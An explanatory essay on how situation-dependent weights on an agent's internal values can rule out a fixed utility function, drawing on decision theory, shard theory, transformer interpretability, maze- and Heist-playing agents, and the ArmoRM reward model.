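# Situation-dependent weights on an agent's internal values, and when no fixed utility function fits

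## What are weights on values, and what would a fixed utility function be?

Economists and decision theorists usually describe an agent by a single ranking of everything that might happen, from best to worst. In any situation, the agent chooses the best available outcome. A utility function represents this ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to better outcomes. Most economists do not ask where the ranking came from.

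We can also start from the criteria inside the agent. An animal looking for a place to feed responds to how much food there is and how likely it is to be eaten there. Suppose each criterion pushes the agent towards some options and away from others, and the agent adds up these pushes and chooses the option with the highest total. If the relative strengths of the criteria stay fixed, the agent chooses exactly as the economist's chooser does. If they change with the situation, the agent still adds up its reasons each time, but there may be no single ranking that explains all of its choices. People seem to do something like this. Neural networks can too, since they add internal signals together while other parts of the network strengthen or weaken those signals depending on the input.

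### Scores, weights and a forager

An *option* is something the agent could do now. A *value* is an internal criterion that scores options, and v_i(a) stands for the score that value number i gives to option a. A *weight* is the number that multiplies a value's score before the agent adds the scores up. Weights may depend on the *context*, c, so the weight on value i is w_i(c). The total score of an option is then

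S(a, c) = Σ_i w_i(c) · v_i(a)

where the sum runs over all the agent's values. The simplest agent of this kind works out S for every option and takes the highest. The context enters this formula only through the weights; the scores v_i(a) stay put. That is a real restriction, because a change in the world could just as well alter how much food a site holds, and then a score would move and not a weight.

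Take a forager with two values, food and safety, and two sites to choose from.

| | Food | Safety | Total with weights (1, 1) | Total with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 8 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Site B | 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 |

With equal weights, the forager chooses site A, which scores 11 to B's 10. If the weight on safety doubles, it chooses B, which then scores 17 to A's 14, although neither site has changed. A is five points ahead on food and B is four points ahead on safety, so the choice flips when the safety weight exceeds 1.25 times the food weight.

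Only the ratio of the weights matters for which site ranks highest, so the forager chooses A at weights of (10, 10), just as it does at (1, 1). The ratio sets how much of one value the forager would trade for the other. At (1, 2), it would give up at most two points of food for one point of safety. The weights don't affect how two sites compare when both values favor the same one. A site with less food and less safety than B ranks below B at any positive weights.

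### From scores to probabilities

The forager so far always takes the top site. Many real choosers are less regular. A language model, for example, produces text by repeatedly picking a next word (or piece of one), usually with some randomness. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the two steps. The network first computes a *logit*, a raw score that can be any real number, for every word in its vocabulary. The *softmax* rule then turns the logits into probabilities by making each word's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. In the book's simplified example, four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

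If the forager's total scores serve as its logits, the same rule reads

P(a) = exp(S(a, c)/τ) / Σ_b exp(S(b, c)/τ)

where the sum runs over the options b on offer and τ is the *temperature*, a number that sets how random the choice is. With two options, everything depends on the gap between their scores. At temperature 1 and equal weights, A leads by one point and the forager goes there with probability of about 0.73. At weights (1, 2), A trails by three points and the probability drops to about 0.05. So a modest change in one weight turns a fairly likely choice into a rare one.

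Dividing every score by the temperature τ has the same effect as dividing every weight by τ, so the overall size of the weights now affects behaviour, though it is irrelevant to a forager that always takes the top site. Going from (1, 1) to (2, 2) leaves A in front but raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Jurafsky and Martin explain that low temperatures push a language model towards always giving its most likely word, and high ones towards picking at random. A context that scaled up all the weights by the same factor would therefore make the forager more likely to choose the site it already favours, whereas one that changed their ratio could change which site it favours.

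### What a fixed utility function would have to do

The textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) defines a utility function in terms of a preference relation, "x is at least as good as y". The relation must be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A utility function u represents the relation if u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x is at least as good as y.

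Such a function always exists on a finite set. To prove this, we can assign 1 to the worst alternatives, 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on until every alternative has a number. This works even for rankings that look nothing like a weighted sum, such as that of a forager that always goes to the safest site and considers food only to break ties.

The utility numbers also give only the order of the options. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* explains that applying any strictly increasing function to a utility function gives another one that represents the same ranking. For the forager at equal weights, 11 and 10 could be replaced with 2 and 1, or with 1,000 and 0. Logits differ because the size of the gap between them determines the probability.

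People violate transitivity quite easily. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire with 36 questions, each comparing two of nine holiday packages. Of about 1,300 sets of answers, 85% violated transitivity at least once. Nine packages make 84 triples, and the median respondent was inconsistent on six of them. The questionnaire was long and tiring by design, so these figures don't measure how people choose when they take care.

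So far we have discussed rankings, but an observer sees only choices. Osborne and Rubinstein call a choice function (a rule that picks one alternative from every set the agent might face) *rationalizable* if some ranking makes the chosen alternative the best one in every set. They require it to be the *unique* best. If it only had to be among the best, indifference between all alternatives would explain any behaviour.

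A *fixed utility representation* is a single function U, defined on outcomes, whose maximisation reproduces the agent's choices in every context. Such a function would be useful because anyone who knew it could predict what the agent would choose in situations where nobody had yet observed its choices.

Within any single context, S(a, c) with c held constant is a utility function over the sites that fits the forager's choices. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, study a very similar class of choosers, in which each circumstance triggers its own ordering and the agent picks the top alternative in that ordering. But no function of the site alone fits the forager's choices across contexts, because the choice at weights (1, 1) requires U(A) > U(B) and the choice at (1, 2) requires U(B) > U(A). Setting U(A) = U(B) would allow either site in both contexts, so it wouldn't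 predict which one the forager chooses.

The contradiction disappears if feeding at A with a predator nearby and feeding at A in peace count as separate outcomes, because U can then give them different numbers. But the same move works for any change of context. If we always write the context into the outcome, U is just S under another name and every pattern of choice has a utility function, so saying that an agent has one tells us nothing. Whether a fixed utility function fits in a meaningful sense therefore depends on which changes of context really make a different outcome, and "context" covers several different things.

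### Four things that "context" can mean

The first is the *state of the world*. When a predator moves into the valley, the forager's weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and it switches from A to B. Few people would call this inconsistent. It seems to fit what economists call state-dependent utility, where the worth of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs.

The weights might also depend on how the options are described. A human forager's companion might call B "the sheltered site" one day and "the sparse site" the next, even though the forager knows what both sites contain. If the first wording sets the weights to (1, 2) and the second sets them to (1, 1), the forager's choice depends on the words. Salant and Rubinstein call such a feature a *frame*, which they define as observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives.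 They warn against applying the term too broadly. When a matchmaker picks different men for different women, the woman is not a frame, because each pairing is a different outcome. The predator is not a frame for the same reason.

The holiday questionnaire provides a small real example. Two of the nine packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the same hotel, food and price listed in a different order. Almost everyone who compared the two directly said they were equally good. Yet a quarter of respondents gave inconsistent answers once the comparison included a third package, which was slightly cheaper and had better food but a slightly worse hotel. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this to the order of the features. The pattern would arise if respondents gave more weight to whichever feature was listed first, though the questionnaire was not designed to isolate a mechanism.

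The weights can also depend on the *menu*, the set of options on offer. Suppose the forager discovers site C, with food 2 and safety 5. C is worse than B on both counts, so the forager will never choose it. But if seeing C draws the forager's attention to safety and the weights move to (1, 2), the totals become 14 for A, 17 for B and 12 for C. Adding C to the menu has then made the forager switch from A to B.

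This kind of switch isn't necessarily a mistake. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, in which a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak and orders the salmon. The waiter then says that there are also snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but changes the order to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits both orders, but the diner has a decent reason to switch, because the longer menu gives information about the steak: a kitchen that prepares frog's legs probably knows how to cook one. If site C had given the forager information about predators, its switch would look much more like the first case.

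Finally, the weights can depend on the *moment*, or the agent's own condition. In the morning the forager is hungry and its weights are (1, 1); by evening it has eaten and they are (1, 2). If it decides in the morning to go to A that evening, it will not go there when evening comes. "Moment" covers both hunger, which changes what a meal does for the animal, and the hour, which by itself does not.

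In all four cases, shifting the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 2) switched the agent's choice from A to B. But whether one utility function still fits varies from case to case, and it depends on facts that the scores and weights don't include.

An agent's choice can also change without any change in its weights. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish two ways context can affect a decision. It may change which properties of the options the agent cares about, as when some settings make a person diet-conscious and others do not. This is close to a shift of weights, except that in their framework a property either counts or does not. Alternatively, the agent may consistently care about a property that depends on the context as well as the option. Their example, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, is a dinner guest who politely avoids the largest slice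 of cake and takes the second largest. If the largest slice is removed, the guest will refuse the slice they would otherwise have taken. No ranking of slices by size fits that behaviour, but the guest's concern for manners and appetite for cake may have stayed constant.

### Shard theory

AI research on shifting weights owes much to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", called shards, which past rewards create. For example, a person's reward system responds when a friend smiles, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to meet. This forms a "friendship-shard" that pulls the person towards spending time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

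The idea applies fairly directly to machines. In GreaterWrong's *Shard Theory*, a reference entry that forum users maintain, shards are computations that steer behaviour in biological and artificial neural networks, and reinforcement makes a shard more likely to trigger on similar inputs later. In the forager example, a safety shard is a value whose weight is zero until something like the smell of a predator raises it. With weights (1, 0), the forager considers only food, and A scores higher, 8 to 3.

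Pope and Turner's picture differs from the economist's chooser and from the older idea of a mind as a committee of small rational agents. A shard need not be an agent. It may have no plans or consistent preferences, and it may do nothing in most situations. Shard theorists add that most shards attach to things in the agent's model of the world, so a baby's juice-shard is about juice more than the taste of sugar. They also say that active shards bid for plans they favour, and that the more strategic shards tend to gain control over time, partly by steering the agent away from situations that would activate their rivals.

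At least in its first form, the theory lacked most of the formula at the start of this section. It didn't define a shard precisely, give a procedure for finding one in a network, or specify how much weight each shard carries or how the bids combine into an action. The agent might add the bids, or it might hold a lottery, picking one shard at random, with stronger shards more likely to be picked, and act on that shard's bid alone. The two rules can give different results even for the forager. If the lottery gives food and safety equal chances, the forager goes to A half the time and to B half the time. Lowering A's safety from 3 to 1 doesn't change this, because the food shard still favours A and the safety shard still favours B. Under the weighted sum at (1, 1), the same change lowers A's total from 11 to 9, so the forager goes to B.

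## How does a neural network combine internal influences?

The first accounts of shard theory left open whether the bids of active shards are added together or one is chosen at random. The design of the transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, largely settles this. The network's parts add their outputs to a running total, and the logits depend on that total. How strongly each part contributes varies with the input.

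### Why the influences add

A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers that may have thousands of entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token's vector on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer computes an output of the same length as the vector it receives and adds the two together. The paper calls the running total the *residual stream*. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel, and every head adds its own output to the stream.

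After the last layer, the stream is therefore

h = e + Σ_k o_k

where e is the vector the token started with and o_k is the output of component k, which may be a head or a feed-forward layer. The final step is linear. Each possible next token a has a fixed readout vector r_a, and its logit is the dot product of r_a and h (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

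logit(a) = r_a · e + Σ_k r_a · o_k

The term r_a · o_k is what component k adds directly to the logit of a. Computing these terms is called *direct logit attribution*. The formula omits a rescaling step just before the readout, discussed below. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies the same method within heads, splitting each head's contribution by the earlier token it came from, so that the contributions of different parts of a prompt can be compared.

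Feed-forward layers also break down into thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, a number that depends on the input. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose fixed vector raises the logits of "true" and "yes" and lowers that of "false". They could see this from the trained parameters alone, without running the model.

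This matches the weighted sum S(a, c) = Σ_i w_i(c) · v_i(a) almost exactly. The neuron's activation is the weight w_i(c), and the dot product of its fixed vector with r_a is the score v_i(a). But it would be a stretch to call every neuron a value. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test case, has 46,080 neurons and attention channels of this kind. If a network has something like a concern for safety, that concern could be spread over many of them. A later section covers the harder question of whether an observer could tell the weights and values apart.

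### What makes the weights change

In an attention head, the weights come from a comparison between tokens. For the current token i and each earlier token j (or i itself), the head computes

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the head's input at token j, q_i and k_j are vectors that the head computes from its inputs at the two tokens, and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices. Most implementations also divide the dot products by a constant. The attention weights A_ij are positive and sum to one, so a head that gives more weight to one token must give less to the others. (Researchers call W_V x_j a "value vector", which has nothing to do with values in our sense.)

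Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that separates the attention weights from what they multiply. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and we ignore normalisation, its logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the weights.

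The paper also describes a side effect of this design in one-layer models. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the current word, "in" or "at", determines how much attention the head gives to "keep", but "keep" raises "mind" and "bay" in the same proportions either way. The forager in the previous section had the same limitation, because context could strengthen or weaken its safety value but could not change what counted as safe. Deeper models are more flexible because x_j already depends on the surrounding text by the time it reaches a later head.

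Many feed-forward layers contain explicit gates. In the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the activation of neuron j is

a_j(x) = φ(gate_j · x) × (up_j · x)

where gate_j and up_j are fixed vectors and φ is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. When gate_j · x is very negative, the neuron adds almost nothing, however large the other factor is.

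A toy network for the forager illustrates the effect of a gate. One component responds to food and adds 3 to the logit of site A and 1 to that of site B. A second component responds to safety and contributes −1 to A and 2 to B, with both values multiplied by a gate g = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s measures how strongly the network detects a predator. As s rises from −1.4 to 2.2, g increases from 0.2 to 0.9.

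| | Food component | Safety component, before the gate | Logit at gate 0.2 | Logit at gate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 3 | −1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Site B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

At temperature 1, the probability of choosing A falls from 0.80 to 0.33, and the preferred site changes when the gate is two thirds. Both components' scores for the sites stay the same.

The gate in this example stays between 0 and 1, but real activations can be negative because up_j · x can be. The neuron then lowers the logits it would otherwise raise. Oskin (2026) reports in *Through the Looking Glass* that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in gated models have negative activations. Attention heads can change direction too. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that solves a digit puzzle, in which one head lowers a digit's logit throughout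 a column if the digit is already there and raises it if not. The forager's weights were always positive, so a site that was worse on every value could never win, but this isn't guaranteed in a network because the influence of its components can change sign.

*Mixture-of-experts* models add a more drastic kind of weighting. They replace a single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In a common version,

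output = Σ_{i in T(x)} G_i(x) · E_i(x)

G_i(x) = exp(s_i(x)) / Σ_{m in T(x)} exp(s_m(x))

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, s_i(x) is the score that a small router network gives it, and T(x) is the set of experts with the highest scores. The models in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) have 144 routed experts and use eight at a time, plus one that is always on. The other 136 get a weight of exactly zero, rather like shards that the situation has not activated. Weights can also jump here. If a slight change in the input makes the ninth-ranked expert overtake the eighth, one drops out and the other comes in.

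The remaining source of changing weights is the rescaling just before the readout. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula for the standard version, LayerNorm:

LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of h, γ and β are fixed vectors, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A popular variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean. Both divide the contributions of all components by the same number, so σ acts much like the softmax temperature, apart from a fixed offset due to β. If σ doubled in the toy network, the forager's probability of choosing A would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 at the low gate setting and rise from 0.33 to 0.41 at the high one. The forager would still favour the same site at each setting.

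Networks appear to use this step to control their confidence. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium, which have large output vectors but affect all logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons work mainly through σ. When the researchers replaced each normalisation with division by a constant and briefly retrained the model to adjust to the change, the three neurons no longer had any effect and the model became overconfident.

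In all these designs, the stream is an unweighted sum of all earlier outputs. Some models from 2026 use a weighted sum instead. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a method from the Kimi Team, in which the input to layer l is Σ_i α_{l,i} o_i, where the o_i are the earlier outputs and the α_{l,i} are softmax weights over them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that groups layers into blocks of eight and computes new weights for each token. Because these weights also differ between layers, anyone attributing such a network's logits to its components has to include them.

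### Where the additive picture breaks down

A component's direct contribution includes only its effect on the logits along the path that bypasses later layers. The component also affects the logits indirectly, because it changes the residual stream that later layers take as input.

Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of this in models with two attention layers. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and has now reached "Harry" again, an *induction head* in the second layer attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises its logit. It can attend to the right token only because a head in the first layer has added to each token some information about the token before it. The first head may not directly raise the logit of "Potter", but it sets the second head's attention weights.

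So the effects of removing two components need not add up. In general,

effect of removing both = effect of removing the first + effect of removing the second + interaction

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on a closely related interaction, between a component and the paths that bypass it. The interaction can't exceed the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in those paths, times the maximum curvature of the computation that follows. If that computation is linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero. Adding up effects should therefore work well for small changes to an input and become less reliable for large ones.

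In one well-studied task, the effects of attention heads are far from additive. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from a matching prompt in which no name was repeated. Replacing the 26 circuit heads cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, and replacing the other 118 cut it by 1.44. If the effects added, replacing all 144 would cut the lead by 6.19. It cut the lead by only 3.68, less than replacing the circuit alone. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was working, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit heads were replaced.

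Components also cancel one another on a large scale. Oskin found that, across 18 models, the pushes against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net push in its favour. In one model with the design of GPT-2 small, 53 components account for 90% of the net push towards a typical prediction. If pushes in both directions are counted, the number of components rises to 23,971. Oskin thinks most of this opposing activity comes from layers moving information around and keeping the stream organised, not from support for another token.

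Another test by Oskin supports this. It used pairs of contexts that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so each context had a natural runner-up. On at least 95% of the pairs, the components still raised the runner-up's logit on balance. The runner-up lost because the winner's components were more active, which put the winner ahead by a median of three to five logits. Competition in these models looks more like shifting weight towards one option than vetoing the other.

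### How well direct contributions predict the effect of removal

If influences simply added, the effect of removing a component would equal its direct contribution. In recent measurements, this prediction was off by around half, for at least two reasons.

The first is normalisation. Baroni and colleagues took the final residual stream of GPT-2 Small, subtracted the output of one attention head, and recomputed LayerNorm's standard deviation σ and the logits without rerunning earlier layers. Direct attribution, which holds σ fixed, differed from the recomputed result by 49% of that result's average size. In their version of the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

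Rerunning the later layers brings in the second source. Oskin took the model with the GPT-2 small design, removed the components with the largest contributions, and let the rest of the network recompute. Removing four components lowered the predicted token's logit by 42% of the expected amount. The figure was 50% for 16 components and 47% for 64. The remaining components made up the difference. The attributions were still good at identifying which components mattered. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, whereas removing random components changed at most 5% of them.

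An attention head can contribute strongly to a model's answer without being important to it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studied models that had to find a fact in a long text. It identified heads that pushed strongly towards the right answer while drawing on parts of the text that didn't contain it. Removing these heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

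Researchers call the recovery after a removal *self-repair*. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect, and finds it incomplete and noisy. The name suggests that backup components switch on when something breaks. If they do, it would be hard to use a network's normal behavior to predict what it does after a change.

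Ahmad and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation, that some components partly cancel others even when nothing has been removed. If a component adds 4 to a logit and a later neuron always responds by subtracting 1.5, removing the component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 2.5 instead of 4. The smaller drop looks like a repair, although no new component has become active to compensate.

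To test the idea, they asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal level (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the level for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict. A backup that switched on would stay flat and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

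E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. In 52 of these it was negative, meaning the component opposed the main signal, and did so less as that signal weakened. Lines fitted at three levels of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate levels fairly well.

This gives the additive picture some support, because an indirect effect with a constant slope is nearly as easy to predict as a direct one. But the study covers a single task with one-word answers, the researchers picked components whose output vectors involved words for truth or falsity, and the lines level off when λ goes beyond −1. Results on the name task are more mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads most similar to the main heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Another backup head's effect rose from 0.05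 to 0.31 when the main heads were disabled.

Results about single heads also depend on how the head is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of setting a head's output to zero. One, which is easy to write by accident, acts after the layer has mixed its heads together, so it doesn't isolate any one head. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

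### Do residual networks favour shards?

In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge proposes that shards in a real network would be loosely connected subnetworks, each responsible for a specific behaviour, which compete through something like a softmax. The alternative is "one big circuit", in which everything is so entangled that no part represents a separate behaviour.

Millidge suggests that residual networks may be more likely to develop shards than other deep networks. In a network without a residual stream, an early layer can influence the output only through every layer after it. For example, InceptionV1, an older image classifier, seems to build curve detectors into fur detectors and those into dog detectors, with each stage depending on many parts of the previous one. A residual stream connects every layer directly to the output, so training can strengthen one subnetwork's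 contribution without rebuilding the others. Researchers have also isolated circuits for particular tasks in transformers, including induction and the name task.

The argument is plausible, but Millidge offers it tentatively and mentions another possible reason for transformers' modularity, which is that they have far more parameters than InceptionV1. Some residual networks also lack such a clean sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that ResNets apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself.

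The newer evidence is mixed on whether circuits work independently. Oskin found that eight components were typically enough to reproduce a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero, which suggests that small circuits can do a lot by themselves. But when the name circuit, one of Millidge's examples of a separable circuit, was removed, the heads outside it switched from helping to harming. A direct connection to the output makes separate circuits possible, but they can still depend on each other.

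Shards' influences might not be added together at the output. One reply to the essay proposes that reflex-like shards bid for actions directly, while others bid for control of an internal planner, which carries out the plan that scores highest with the competing shards. The weighing would then happen inside the planner, and the contributions to the final logits might show only the chosen plan. Millidge also noted that hardly anyone had looked inside large networks trained by reinforcement learning, the setting that shard theory mainly describes.

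## What has been found inside trained agents and reward models?

A neural network can have separate values whose weights depend on the input, but training might not produce them. Researchers have looked for them in two small game-playing agents, and the results were quite different. Some reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are designed to compute such weights explicitly.

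### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze, given a picture of the maze. Another team had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner worked about equally well. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead.

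The researchers collected about 5,200 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. (Logistic regression is the softmax rule for two options, with one option's lead over the other calculated as a weighted sum of the features.)

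Mini and colleagues started with eleven features of the maze, six of which individually beat the 71.4% baseline. But the six were strongly correlated, which can make regression coefficients misleading, and only three had coefficients that kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −1.41 | 75.9% |
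| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.58 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.52 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were longer. The evidence for the last one is the weakest. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also fitted the regression to 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. The last coefficient was zero in three of them and positive in one, whereas the other two coefficients were negative in all 13. There is also causal evidence that the number of steps matters, because redrawing a maze to lengthen the path to the cheese, while keeping both straight-line distances the same, made the mouse far less likely to go for it.

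If an agent valued the cheese and the corner at fixed amounts and discounted later rewards, its choices would depend on the number of steps to each, but not on straight-line distance. The straight-line effects therefore count against this simple utility function, but they don't rule out more complicated ones, such as one that gives some reward on every turn for being near the corner, plus a constant amount for the cheese. We also can't tell from the regression whether distance lowers the weight on the cheese or the score of going there.

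About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked eleven channels that seemed to be active where the cheese was, and replaced their activations with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

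So the channels mostly track the cheese but also carry something else. Another test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and by 0.88% with it in the same place. Swapping eleven randomly chosen channels instead changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze, as if the cheese had moved there. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

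In our formula, these channels look more like part of the cheese value's score than its weight, because they carry information about where the cheese is, and editing them changes which squares the mouse heads for. Nobody found the part that sets how much the cheese counts relative to the corner, or a similar set of channels for the corner.

### Do the two influences add?

Turner, a co-author of the maze paper and one of the originators of shard theory, tried changing both influences at once. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the network's activations with the cheese in the maze and without it. The "top-right vector" is the difference between its activations in a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and in the same maze without that path. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and adding the top-right vector drew it to the corner.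 Doing both produced both effects, which Turner describes as roughly additive.

However, adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't keep it away from the corner. If the logits were a linear function of these activations, reversing the sign of a vector would reverse its effect. Very large additions also disrupted the mouse's behaviour. At twenty times the normal strength, the top-right vector sent it down and to the left.

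The cheese result makes sense if subtracting the vector hides the cheese, and in many mazes subtracting it had the same effect as removing the cheese. A stronger signal might not affect a mouse that can already see the cheese. But if subtraction hides the cheese, the combination is weaker evidence that two values add up than it seems, because one influence is removed instead of having its weight reduced. The top-right vector may be closer to a change of weight, since Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it.

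Perhaps the best evidence for a changing weight comes from later experiments with the same network in a maze without walls. Even when the mouse was far from the cheese, a simple classifier could detect from the network's activations whether there was any, with near-perfect accuracy in most layers and 90% accuracy at the output. But the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when it was nearby, and its effect on the later layers had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

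### An agent without separate channels for its targets

A second agent, which researchers studied in 2026, did not have a separate part of its network for each goal, although the cheese channels suggest that an agent might. It plays Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network is similar to the maze network but has five convolutional layers instead of 15.

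The researchers put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and made the agent repeat the same moves. The same channels rose and fell in the same pattern each time, but at a different level for each object, so the target was encoded by how active the channels were rather than by which channels were active. The correlation between the patterns for different objects averaged 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

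This let the researchers change which object the agent took first simply by adding the same offset to every activation in one layer. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the unmodified agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. An offset of 4.8 made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and an offset of -5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, although at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing.

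The researchers explain this with *spatial gating*. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze where the agent still needs to go, and they rise to near zero once it has collected the object there. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Raising every activation therefore makes an early stage resemble a later one, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This doesn't explain why lowering the activations favours the red key, which the researchers also found puzzling.

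The researchers tested the gating more directly by setting activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent always went to the remaining arm, although nothing blocked the others. It avoided the zeroed arms even after the researchers shuffled the objects, so the signal applied to places rather than to particular objects. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough for this effect.

So context can change which target the agent chooses even when no target has an adjustable weight of its own. The later layers of this network have no separate "green-key value". The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features, to try to separate mixed concepts, but these didn't reveal a feature for each object either. The first layer did have separate detectors. Five channels could each identify the blue key with over 90% accuracy, and another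 five could do the same for the red key. But the network combined these signals before choosing a target.

These findings come from one small network in one game, and mostly from a single saved version. The channels' roles drifted during training. The offsets may also change the agent's target through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Setting activations to zero is a fairer test because zero is within their normal range.

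An agent's targets can also change while its values stay the same. An agent that valued only the gem would still pursue the blue key, then the green, then the red, because it needs all three. But in the cross-shaped maze, where the keys were useless, such an agent would have gone straight for the gem, and this one rarely did. It seems to have learned the order of the targets as well as the final goal.

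### Reward models that compute their weights

Developers use reward models to train language models towards answers that people prefer. Most reward models give each answer a single score without showing what went into it. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on an eight-billion-parameter language model, instead rates each answer on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It then combines the ratings:

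R(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x) · r′_i(x, y)

r′_i(x, y) = r_i(x, y) − λ_i · r_verbose(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_i is the rating on objective i, and g_i is its weight. A small gating network takes ArmoRM's internal representation of the prompt as input and computes the weights with a softmax. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily for prompts likely to elicit dangerous answers, and helpfulness to count more for requests for help with maths.

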